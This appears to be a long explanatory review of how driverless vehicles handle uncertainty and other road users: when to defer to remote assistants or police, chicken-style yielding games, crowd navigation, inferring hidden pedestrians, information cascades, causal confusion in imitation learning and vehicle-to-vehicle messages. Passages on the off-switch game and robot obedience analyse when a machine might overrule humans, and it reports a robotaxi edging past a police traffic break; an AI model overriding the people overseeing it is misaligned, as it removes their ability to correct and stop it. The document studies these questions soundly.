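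Suppose that driving past the stopped lorry is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so a car without help should stay where it is and get 0. Deferring to a perfect human yields 0.6. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, deferring yields

0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.8*e* = 0.6 − 1.4*e*.

This is better than stopping as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so even a helper who is wrong four times in ten is slightly better than none. At *e* = 0.5 the helper's answer is no better than chance, and deferring gives −0.1, halfway between the values of acting alone and stopping.

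The car's own confidence changes the result a great deal:

| Car's confidence that passing is right | Best result without help | Result of deferring | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (stop) | 0.6 − 1.4*e* | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 0.7 (pass) | 0.9 − 1.1*e* | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 0.97 (pass) | 0.99 − 1.01*e* | 2% of the time |

A car that is 99% confident should therefore ignore instructions from anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Like the decision to ask for help, this rule depends on a confidence estimate that may be wrong. A car that has confidently mistaken a flooded street for a wet one would ignore a man waving it back.

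Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a person, giving the example of a car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, this human wrongly stops the car in 27% of cases where passing is right and wrongly lets it go in 12% of cases where passing is bad, and deferring yields 0.34. This pattern fits an attentive person at the roadside better than a remote assistant who cannot see the danger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

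### Blind obedience and its alternatives

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to a long series of orders. It compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever is best according to that estimate. It proved that if the human sometimes errs and the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot of the second kind outperforms the one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more erratic the human, the more the robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns.

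The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot then disobeys too often and may do worse than one that obeys blindly. For example, a police officer might direct cars over a pavement because of a gas leak. If the vehicle's software contains nothing about gas leaks, the order looks like a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient.

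Unfamiliar situations often involve a consideration that the designers left out, so the case for obedience is stronger there than in routine driving. Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect such omissions. Under one common estimation method, a robot with a complete model would nearly always follow the human's first order. If that order makes no sense under the robot's model, the robot should suspect that the model is incomplete and defer to the human. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

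Both models involve only one human, whose interests the robot shares. A police officer, a passenger and the driver behind may want different things, and neither model helps a vehicle choose between them.

### Weighing a helper's answer

A remote assistant's answer is evidence that a vehicle can combine with what its sensors detect. Suppose a vehicle approaches a school bus in the United States, where drivers must stop if the bus's red lights are flashing. The software is 95% sure that the lights are flashing. It asks a remote assistant, who is wrong 5% of the time, whether they are, and the assistant answers "no".

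In 10,000 encounters like this, the signals are active in 9,500, and the helper wrongly answers "no" in 475 of those. They are inactive in the other 500, and the helper correctly answers "no" in 475 of those. Half of the "no" answers are therefore wrong. The vehicle should now be 50% sure that the signals are active, and it should still wait, because children may be crossing. A vehicle that treated the answer as final would pass the bus and be wrong half the time. (The question is a practical one, as a case in Austin, Texas, showed.)

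How much more evidence the vehicle needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly passing the bus is 200 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the vehicle should pass only when the probability of active signals is below 0.5%. A second independent helper who also answers "no" would lower the probability from 50% to 5%, and a third would lower it to 0.3%. But three people looking at the same blurred video are not independent. Whatever misled one is likely to mislead the others, so a clearer view of the bus would help more than extra opinions.

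If the software reports 95% for every yellow vehicle with lights on it, the helper's answer deserves much more weight.

### Who may give an override

An officer's instruction is more than evidence, because it changes what the vehicle is supposed to do. A vehicle should normally stop at a red light, but if an officer waves traffic through, it should go. The vehicle has to determine whether the person has authority, whether the signal is meant for this vehicle and what it means, but it does not have to estimate whether the officer has made a good decision.

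A vehicle should be surer that an instruction is valid when wrongly obeying it would do more harm. If wrongly proceeding does 200 times as much harm as correctly proceeding does good, the vehicle should be more than 99.5% sure that an instruction to go is valid. Stopping for a prankster may delay it by only a minute. Designers can therefore let almost anyone stop a slow vehicle in a safe place, but let very few people instruct it to break an ordinary traffic rule. The drawback is that almost anyone can then hold the vehicle up.

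Each way of checking authority has a weakness. A vehicle can recognise a uniform or a flashing light, but an impostor can copy either. A remote assistant can judge the whole scene, but that takes time. A digitally signed radio message is hard to forge but requires equipment and prior agreement. Just after a collision, the person directing traffic may be a passing driver who has no authority but is the only one who knows that someone is lying in the road.

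Officers do not always use a recognised signal either. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on a Bay Area motorway so that debris could be cleared. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and an officer swerved into the gap to block it. The car then stayed behind with the other traffic. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that the agency had not communicated with the company about the incident. The other drivers had worked out from the patrol cars' movements that they should stay back. The off-switch game skips this step and assumes a robot that already knows a human is trying to stop it.

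### Giving way as a game of chicken

Usually nobody with authority is present, and road users have to settle for themselves who goes first. Suppose that two driverless cars meet at the gap beside the lorry, and each can go or wait. The payoffs are those of the game of chicken, with the first car's payoff given first:

| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
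| **First car waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other car goes with probability *q*, a car that goes gets (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q* on average, and a car that waits gets 0. These are equal when *q* = 1/101. If both cars go with that probability, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Both cars then wait 98% of the time. In almost all other cases one car passes, and they crash about once in 10,000 encounters. If they made the same random choice every two seconds, the standoff would last about 100 seconds on average, and one standoff in 201 would end in a crash. Making the cars more careful prolongs the wait, because if a crash counts as −1,000,000, each car goes only about once in a million tries.

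In the two better equilibria, one car always goes and the other always waits, but two identical cars without a shared priority rule or radio link cannot choose between these equilibria.

Real road users also adjust their speed as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a series of small games, now known as Sequential Chicken. On each turn, each side moves towards the crossing point either slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). The best strategy is to yield with a low probability at first and a higher one as the distance shrinks. As soon as one side slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first. Fox and colleagues found that if each side can show its intentions only through its position, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. Otherwise, an opponent could win every time by refusing to slow down.

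### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is competing with it. Once the surroundings become complex enough, planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a workable path usually exists.

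One apparent cause is uncertainty. Suppose a robot is on a pavement three metres wide, and its software assumes a pedestrian may drift up to 0.3 metres per second to either side. After five seconds, that one person's possible positions cover the full width. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person would do little to help. If four people are walking abreast towards the robot, they block the pavement even if the software predicts exactly where each of them is heading. In reality, one of them would step aside, but the software fails to find a path because it treats people as obstacles that do not react to the robot.

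Their solution is *joint prediction*. The software generates many possible futures, each containing a path for the robot and one for every person nearby. It gives each future a score:

score = *ψ* × *p*(robot's path) × *p*(person 1's path) × *p*(person 2's path) × …

Each *p* measures how plausible a path is on its own, and *ψ* is a factor that shrinks when any two paths come too close together. The robot takes the first step of its path in the highest-scoring future, observes what people do and recalculates. A future in which the robot advances and someone moves half a step aside can score higher than one in which the robot stands still.

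Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this over about three months in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

| Method of control | Unsafe runs |
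|---|---|
| Predicting each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Joint prediction | 28% of 89 |
| Joint prediction, with people's likely destinations | 19% of 108 |
| Moving forward only when the way is clear | None, but no progress in dense crowds |
| Human remote control | None of 85 |

The software that predicted each person's movements separately often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd and came too close to them. The purely cautious method stopped working above about 0.55 people per square metre. Even without information about people's destinations, which came from earlier observations of the same cafeteria, joint prediction was more than twice as safe as separate prediction. This suggests that a general model of how people make room may be more useful in an unfamiliar place than detailed knowledge of somewhere else.

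Joint prediction can be dangerous if the other person does not cooperate. A robot whose plan relies on someone stepping aside needs that person to notice it. People in the cafeteria hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so Trautman and colleagues gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A 19% rate of unsafe runs is tolerable only for a slow robot with an operator beside it. A car would need far better evidence before moving forward on the assumption that a pedestrian would stop.

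### Whether people exploit vehicles that always yield

If people do react to vehicles, they may also learn which ones will give way to them. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, predicted that pedestrians in cities full of driverless cars would cross wherever they liked. Pedestrians who have priority often still give way to human drivers because the driver may be drunk or distracted, but they would not have that reason to give way to a driverless car.

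With the payoffs above, a small difference in risk can change whether a pedestrian should cross. A pedestrian who gains 1 by crossing first and loses 100 in a collision should step out if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1/101. If pedestrians think that 2% of human drivers would fail to stop, they should wait. If they think that the figure for driverless cars is 0.01%, they should go. A safer car therefore gets a worse result in the game, even though the pedestrian's attitude to risk is the same.

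Pedestrians can rely on a driverless car to yield only where it has room to brake. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, so stepping out 10 metres in front of it is dangerous even if it is programmed to yield. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore applies best to slow, dense city centres. He also expected cyclists to ride more freely in front of driverless cars, and the cars to cut in front of one another, because the approaching car would reliably brake.

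The available observations support part of the prediction. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) cites a video analysis of automated transport systems for the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that always stops. In the cafeteria, one man noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, and he kept moving to stay in front of it. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a review and video study of robots in transit spaces, similarly describes children playing with a robot's sensors. But it also reports that people repeatedly clear space for robots and adapt to their movements, which gives the robots priority without their requesting it.

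Reports about robotaxis are harder to interpret. Before Waymo changed its driving style in 2025, passengers and other road users complained that its cars waited for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitated too long when merging, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). These complaints show that excessive caution causes delays, but not that other road users deliberately exploited it. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, saw Waymo cars repeatedly get stuck at the same right turn. FOX 11 could not establish whether pedestrians, the kerb, the signals or a software fault was responsible, according to its report *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*.

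None of this tests Millard-Ball's original prediction, which was about cities where driverless cars dominate. Most cars are still driven by people, so pedestrians who stop checking for inattentive drivers put themselves at risk. Some of the pedestrians who would cross more freely already have the legal right to cross but currently give it up out of fear, so not every loss for the car is exploitation.

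### Making vehicles harder to exploit

In theory, a vehicle can discourage people from pushing in front by not always yielding. If a pedestrian gains 1 by going first and loses *L* when the vehicle keeps going, the vehicle must keep going with a probability of at least 1/(1 + *L*) to deter the pedestrian. This is about 1% for a loss of 100 and about one in a million for a loss of a million. Even so, the car would have to be programmed to accept a chance of hitting someone it could have avoided, and regulators seem unlikely to approve that.

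A milder threat may be enough. People dislike a vehicle coming very close even if it doesn't touch them, so the vehicle can impose a small loss by continuing to creep forward. Under the formula, it must then do so more often, with a probability of 25% for a loss of 3.

Soni and Fox carried out the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, an operator on board could stop it instantly, and the participants had to walk in small steps. The software used the model to choose between full and half speed. As the model predicts, the proportion of people who had yielded rose from almost zero at four metres from the crossing point to nearly 100% close to it. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but this is weak evidence of who would normally win, because the experimenter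 moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when it treated a collision as only as bad as losing three seconds. That is implausibly low for being hit by a car, so the participants were probably weighing the discomfort of a near miss with a very slow vehicle that a human could stop. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the people involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would not otherwise have been so aggressive. They pushed harder because they trusted the vehicle to stop, which is a small example of what Millard-Ball predicted. The experiment supports the model's general form but cannot show how much assertiveness would work on a street.

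Waymo's cars have become more assertive, though not necessarily for this reason. Bindley (2025), in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described cars that used to let others go first at stop signs and now drive less patiently around pedestrians. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) reports that the company's own term was "confidently assertive", and also mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Assertiveness is riskier when a car has misunderstood the situation. Edging into a gap is reasonable in slow traffic but wrong when police are holding the traffic back, and a car that cannot distinguish the two situations would do better to hesitate.

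Millard-Ball also mentions changing pedestrians' incentives by removing crossings, putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking rules more strictly. A fine deters people if the amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the value of the time they save, but it has no effect on people who already have priority. Alternatively, Millard-Ball writes, cities could accept the result, give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge of the centre.

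### Estimating how selfish other drivers are

A vehicle that can predict who will give way does not have to treat everyone alike. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how much weight people give to others' rewards compared with their own. They express it as an angle *φ* and assume that each driver maximises

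*g* = cos(*φ*) × own reward + sin(*φ*) × other's reward.

An egoistic driver has an angle *φ* of 0° and ignores the other driver's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weights both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other driver's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose braking to let a car turn left lowers an oncoming driver's reward by 1 and raises the turning driver's by 3. The oncoming driver brakes if 3 sin(*φ*) exceeds cos(*φ*), which is true for any angle between about 18° and 90°.

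The vehicle estimates the other driver's angle from how that driver moves. It calculates the path the driver would take at each possible angle, compares these with the actual path and favours the angles whose paths match best. It then predicts what both vehicles will do next and plans its own movement accordingly.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on a California motorway. Their baseline assumed that other vehicles would keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, treating every driver as an egoist who responds to others reduced the error by 5%, choosing the single best angle for each driver reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle continuously reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing drivers to differ in how much they consider others. In a separate simulation, an automated car waiting to turn left let two egoistic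 drivers pass and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down.

Human drivers could still exploit the method by behaving selfishly towards a car known to give way to selfish drivers. The estimates are also poor until the vehicles start to affect each other, which may leave little time to use them. In one recorded merge, a driver appeared egoistic, became more prosocial for a few seconds while making room, and then appeared egoistic again. In that case, the angle describes the driver's behaviour at that moment rather than a stable trait.

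The software can also misjudge drivers in unfamiliar situations, because it learned what drivers value from ordinary motorway traffic and treats any departure from its predictions as a difference in selfishness. If an oncoming driver refuses to leave a gap beside the stopped lorry, the software may classify the driver as selfish, but the driver may have seen someone standing in front of the lorry, hidden from the car behind it.

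## Copying other road users

Other road users, like the oncoming driver beside the lorry, often have a better view than a driverless vehicle, so copying them can help it. Copying covers three practices, which go wrong for different reasons. *Following* means doing what the vehicle ahead is doing now, such as pulling out round the lorry because the last three cars did. *Inference* means working out from people's behaviour what they have probably seen, then acting on it. *Imitation learning* happens before the vehicle reaches the road, when engineers train its software to reproduce recorded human driving.

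### Braking as evidence of a hidden pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car and a human-driven car approach a crossing side by side, and the human-driven car blocks the driverless car's view of the kerb. The human driver brakes for no visible reason. Suppose also that a pedestrian is crossing on 2% of such approaches, and that drivers brake 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. In 1,000 approaches, drivers brake 18 times for a pedestrian and 49 times for some other reason. The braking therefore raises the probability of a pedestrian from 2% to 27% (18/67), which is good reason for the driverless car to slow down. If the human driver keeps going, the probability falls to 0.2%.

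Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, built a planner on this reasoning. It needs an estimate of how likely drivers are to brake with and without a pedestrian there. Sun and colleagues assume that drivers roughly minimise a cost, which the software learns from demonstrations, and that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

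P(action | hidden situation) ∝ e^(−cost of the action in that situation).

Drivers are unlikely to brake on an empty road, because it wastes time, or to keep going when a pedestrian is crossing, because the consequences are extremely serious. The software multiplies these likelihoods by its previous probability estimates, rescales the results to add up to 1, and chooses the movement with the lowest expected penalty. It repeats this every tenth of a second.

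A simulation of the crossing compared three planners. An aggressive planner ignored the hidden area, braked hard when the pedestrian appeared and still failed to yield. A conservative planner always assumed a pedestrian was there, so it slowed down even when the human driver did not. The third planner, which used the human driver's behaviour, prepared to stop before the view cleared and kept a fairly high speed when the human driver did.

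This was a single simulated scene, so it shows that the method works if drivers react to pedestrians as expected, but not how reliably they do. A real driver may brake to look at a parking space or fail to notice someone in dark clothes. The planner also ignores possibilities below a set probability, to prevent very unlikely events from unduly affecting its plan. With a threshold of 1%, it would ignore the pedestrian in the example above once the human driver kept going.

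Real junctions have many drivers, and one movement can have several explanations. For example, a car moving at constant speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, designed a method for such cases that treats each visible driver as a sensor for the road ahead of them. A neural network takes one second of the driver's movement and produces several possible maps of an area of 20 by 30 metres ahead, each with a probability. The maps mark every square metre as free or occupied. The software then combines the maps from all visible drivers and uses the result only for areas that the vehicle's own sensors cannot reach. For a driver who was slowing down, the two most likely maps both showed something ahead, while for one at constant speed, a free road and an occupied one were about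 equally likely.

Itkina and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a real junction without traffic lights, from the viewpoint of 578 vehicles. It classified 72% of the hidden squares correctly, compared with 68% for an earlier version of the idea. However, it recognised only 66% of the occupied squares, compared with 83% for the earlier version, which was more inclined to classify squares as occupied. Most hidden squares are free, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often the method misses a vehicle, which is the most important error. The method runs at 56 updates a second, which is fast enough for real use. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) applied the idea to robots in crowds. At this accuracy, a car can use the inferred map to decide when to slow down, but not to decide that it is safe to pull out.

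At one point in the recordings, four visible drivers had stopped for a car that the vehicle could not detect. Combining their maps correctly gave a high probability that the hidden area was occupied. But the calculation assumes that the four drivers reacted independently. If each stop alone would raise the probability of a hidden car from 50% to 80% (odds of 4 to 1), four independent stops would raise it to 99.6% (256 to 1). If three of the drivers stopped only because the car in front had stopped, the correct figure would still be 80%.

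### How a line of followers can all be wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an *informational cascade* as a situation in which it is best for someone to copy the people ahead regardless of their own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. A has a slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person relies on reputation and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing new from that choice, so they are in the same position and choose A too, as does everyone after them.

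The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) illustrates the mathematics with a classroom experiment. An urn holds three marbles, two of one colour and one of another. Each student privately draws a marble, puts it back and publicly guesses the majority colour. Each draw has a two-in-three chance of matching the majority.

The same numbers can describe the lorry. Suppose the way past it is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and each driver gets a glimpse of the road that is right two times in three. The first driver's glimpse suggests that the way is clear, so that driver passes. The second driver does the same. (If the second glimpse had suggested that the way was blocked, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and Banerjee assumes that people then follow their own information.) The third driver can therefore infer that both earlier glimpses were favourable, but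 the third driver's own glimpse suggests that the way is blocked. Each favourable glimpse doubles the odds that the way is clear and each unfavourable one halves them, so the odds are

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1.

The way is still probably clear, so the third driver should pass. The third driver would have passed whatever the glimpse suggested, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice, as does every later driver.

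The first two drivers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and everyone behind them then makes the same mistake. The same calculation for the urn appears in lecture notes from Jackson State University (2015). The third driver's risk is higher because two cars have already passed, which rules out the cases in which the first two drivers disagreed. Those two are both right with probability 4/9, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five. If the third driver's own glimpse contradicts their choice, the chance that they are wrong rises to one in three. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and under that rule the first two drivers start a mistaken cascade two times in nine.

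If 100 drivers had each reported their own glimpse, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 1,000. But a line of 100 cars that have all passed the lorry may provide only as much information as two drivers' glimpses.

People often follow others on slight evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a 1969 experiment in which researchers' accomplices stared up at nothing and drew crowds who did the same.

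Because so little evidence supports a cascade, a small amount of new evidence can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public information can do this even when it is weaker than one person's private information. One car reversing out from behind the lorry should outweigh the dozens that went past. A vehicle with better sensors can also break the cascade. If its sensors are right nine times in ten, an unfavourable reading divides the odds that the way is clear by nine, leaving a probability of only 31%. The vehicle should wait, which gives the drivers behind it new evidence.

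Mistakes about physical obstacles often correct themselves in this way, because drivers who meet a blocked road have to come back, but mistakes about rules may not. Cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus keep going, so their movement doesn't warn the next driver. Other cars passed the bus this way in the Austin case before the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

### Why a fleet provides little independent evidence

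Shared software, which can make a whole fleet ask for help at once, also makes its cars less useful as evidence. If ten robotaxis from one company have passed the lorry, some of their possible errors differ, because each approached at a different time and angle, but others are common to all ten. When the errors of any two cars have a correlation of *ρ*, the average reading of *n* cars is about as informative as that of

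*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten cars are worth 1.8 independent cars, and even 1,000 are worth slightly less than two. Human drivers also share some errors, but a few who arrived separately could provide better evidence than a whole fleet. A robotaxi that follows another from the same fleet is close to copying itself.

Banerjee found that a group can do better if its first few members cannot see one another's choices. A fleet operator could apply this by having each vehicle assess the scene before it receives reports of what the others did. Vehicles could also share what they detected as well as what they did. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that if people can see their predecessors' private evidence, and not only their actions, enough contrary evidence eventually reverses a mistake. A report that the lorry's driver is unloading boxes is therefore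 more useful than a report that another car passed. Sharing evidence doesn't remove errors caused by software the vehicles share, and drivers who receive the same news may all switch to the same route.

### Learning the wrong cause from human drivers

In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, engineers give a neural network recordings of what a driver could see and train it to predict what the driver did. The network may predict correctly by using something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it, a problem called *causal confusion*.

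In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict most braking from the light alone. In the recordings, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives well.

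De Haan and colleagues reproduce similar results from a realistic driving simulation. One version of the software received the car's past path as well as the current scene, and the other received only the scene. The first version predicted recorded driving better. But when it drove, it covered just over half the distance that the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although the results varied widely.

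*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of this error, called the *copycat problem*. If a recorded driver waits at a red light for 60 time steps and then drives for 40, a program that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the step when the light turns green. It scores about 99%, but on the road it would never set off. The problem arises when a driver's successive actions are similar and the software can work out the previous action from its inputs, as is usually the case in driving. Software trained on drivers waiting behind stopped lorries could learn the same habit and wait indefinitely.

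De Haan and colleagues' remedy resembles asking for help. They trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, found the situations where its actions varied most with the choice of subset, and asked an expert what to do there. In a second approach, the software tried out the subsets and favoured those that scored best. This approach found the true causes in two simple control tasks within tens of trials and also worked in video games, where asking the expert did not help. They had not yet applied either approach to realistic driving.

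Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal representation. They trained the first network to predict the next action while making the previous one as hard as possible to recover. On a simulated two-legged walker, the average score rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On a simulated humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. The method did not yet significantly improve results when the inputs were images, which makes it less useful for driving.

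### What recent driving models have done about it

In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), Huang, Qu and colleagues argue that the human driver's path is a poor training target because it includes habits and small steering errors that nothing on the road explains. They therefore replace points on it with nearby points on the lane's centre line during training. They also penalise planned paths that would overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the software's actions affect what happens next, their model achieved a driving score of 78.08 and a mean success rate of 48.64%, well above earlier methods. The method keeps the human's path where no centre line is nearby, so it offers less protection when the right course leaves the marked lanes, as it may at a crash site.

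Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, deal with misleading context. If the cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, the software may learn to slow down for junctions rather than for braking cars. It may then slow at an empty junction and react late to a braking car elsewhere. Their remedy, *backdoor adjustment*, weights each context by how common it is overall, instead of by how often it accompanies a particular cue:

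P(slowing | do(cue)) = Σ P(slowing | cue, context) × P(context).

The "do" means that the formula estimates what would happen if someone added the cue to a scene without changing anything else.

Suppose drivers slow down in 90% of scenes at junctions and 10% of scenes elsewhere, and shopfronts have no influence on them. Junctions make up 20% of all scenes but 80% of the scenes with shopfronts. Drivers then slow down in 74% of scenes with shopfronts (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so shopfronts look like a reason to brake. The adjusted figure weights junctions by their share of all scenes, which gives 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). This matches the rate across all scenes, as it should when shopfronts have no effect.

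Tang and colleagues report the best planning accuracy and safety so far on nuScenes, a collection of real recordings in which 75% of the scenes show driving straight ahead. The nuScenes test compares planned paths with recorded ones, and they acknowledge that software can do very well on such tests by relying on the vehicle's own past motion. They therefore also tested their method on Bench2Drive. More fundamentally, the method takes its contexts from the training recordings, so it cannot adjust for a context missing from them, such as a power cut.

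Other researchers have tried different kinds of guidance. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to reduce causal confusion. Several recent models add a component that understands language, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge. It argues that the improvement from language may come from new shortcuts, and that standard driving scores cannot distinguish these from causal reasoning. Tang and colleagues add that such a model's explanation can sound plausible but be unrelated to how the model reached its decision. A remote assistant who relied on that explanation could answer the wrong question.

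### When copying is justified

Copying is most useful when other drivers can see more than the vehicle's sensors can. Drivers coming the other way have just passed the front of the lorry, so a steady stream of oncoming cars is good evidence that the road beyond it is open. Three cars that pulled out from behind the lorry are weaker evidence, because their drivers' view was also blocked.

The other drivers must also face the same rules and have the same abilities as the vehicle copying them. A motorcyclist can fit through a gap that a car cannot, and an ambulance may cross a line that a taxi may not. Drivers who ignore the rules or the risks weaken the evidence. Suppose half of all drivers would pass the lorry whatever they saw, while the rest rely on a glimpse that is right two times in three. A driver then passes with probability 5/6 if the way is clear and 2/3 if it is blocked, so each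 pass multiplies the odds that it is clear by 1.25 instead of 2. Three independent passes raise the probability that the way is clear from 50% to 66%, compared with 89% if every driver had relied on their own glimpse.

Those figures assume that the drivers chose independently, which is hard to establish from outside. If three cars pass bumper to bumper, the second and third drivers may just be following the first. Their choices are more likely to be independent if they arrive minutes apart and each pause to look. The vehicle needs more independent evidence before copying a riskier manoeuvre. Joining a line of braking cars usually delays it by a few seconds, but following a car across the centre line can end in a head-on collision. At 66%, a driverless car has good reason to ask a remote assistant about passing the lorry, but not to pass it unaided.

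## Broadcasting plans by radio

The car behind the lorry would have less to infer if oncoming vehicles broadcast by radio what they had detected and were about to do. Radio messages can also reach places that cameras and laser scanners cannot, such as round a bend or beyond a queue.

### What vehicles can send

The most basic message contains a vehicle's position, speed and heading. European standards call it a cooperative awareness message, and American ones call it a basic safety message. In the track trials reported in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024), cars sent one every tenth of a second. In ordinary traffic the average interval was about 0.4 seconds, according to *CAMASA* (2026), a dataset of messages that roadside receivers collected mainly from Volkswagens with factory-fitted radios. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels between five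 and six metres in 0.4 seconds.

A hazard warning goes out only in response to an event, such as a growing traffic jam. According to *Analytical Model of NR-V2X Mode 2 with Re-Evaluation Mechanism* (2025), the sender then repeats it at fixed intervals in case the first transmission is lost. *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (2026) describes two richer kinds of message. One lists the objects a vehicle's sensors have detected, and the other contains the vehicle's planned path.

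| Message | When a vehicle sends it | Example at the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | Up to ten times a second | An oncoming car is 150 metres away |
| Hazard warning | When the hazard appears, then repeatedly | The lane is blocked |
| Detected objects | Up to ten times a second | Two people are standing in front of the lorry |
| Planned path | When the plan changes, or about once a second | The car will pull out in three seconds |
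| Whole route | At the start of a trip and after each change | A van two streets away will come this way |

A vehicle's whole route matters to other vehicles far outside direct radio range, so the vehicle would normally send it over the mobile network to a navigation service or a fleet's control centre.

Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, compared two ways of encoding a planned path. A vehicle can send limits on its motion, such as staying in its lane at 22 to 25 metres per second for the next five seconds, which takes 51 bytes. It can instead list the stretch of road it will occupy at each future moment, which is easier for the receiver to interpret but took 431 to 1,231 bytes. On a rural highway in Michigan, most of the short messages arrived from up to about 200 metres away, and a few arrived from 1,000 metres.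 Longer messages got lost more often. Messages of all lengths arrived less reliably on an urban highway, where traffic, buildings and bridges obstructed the signal.

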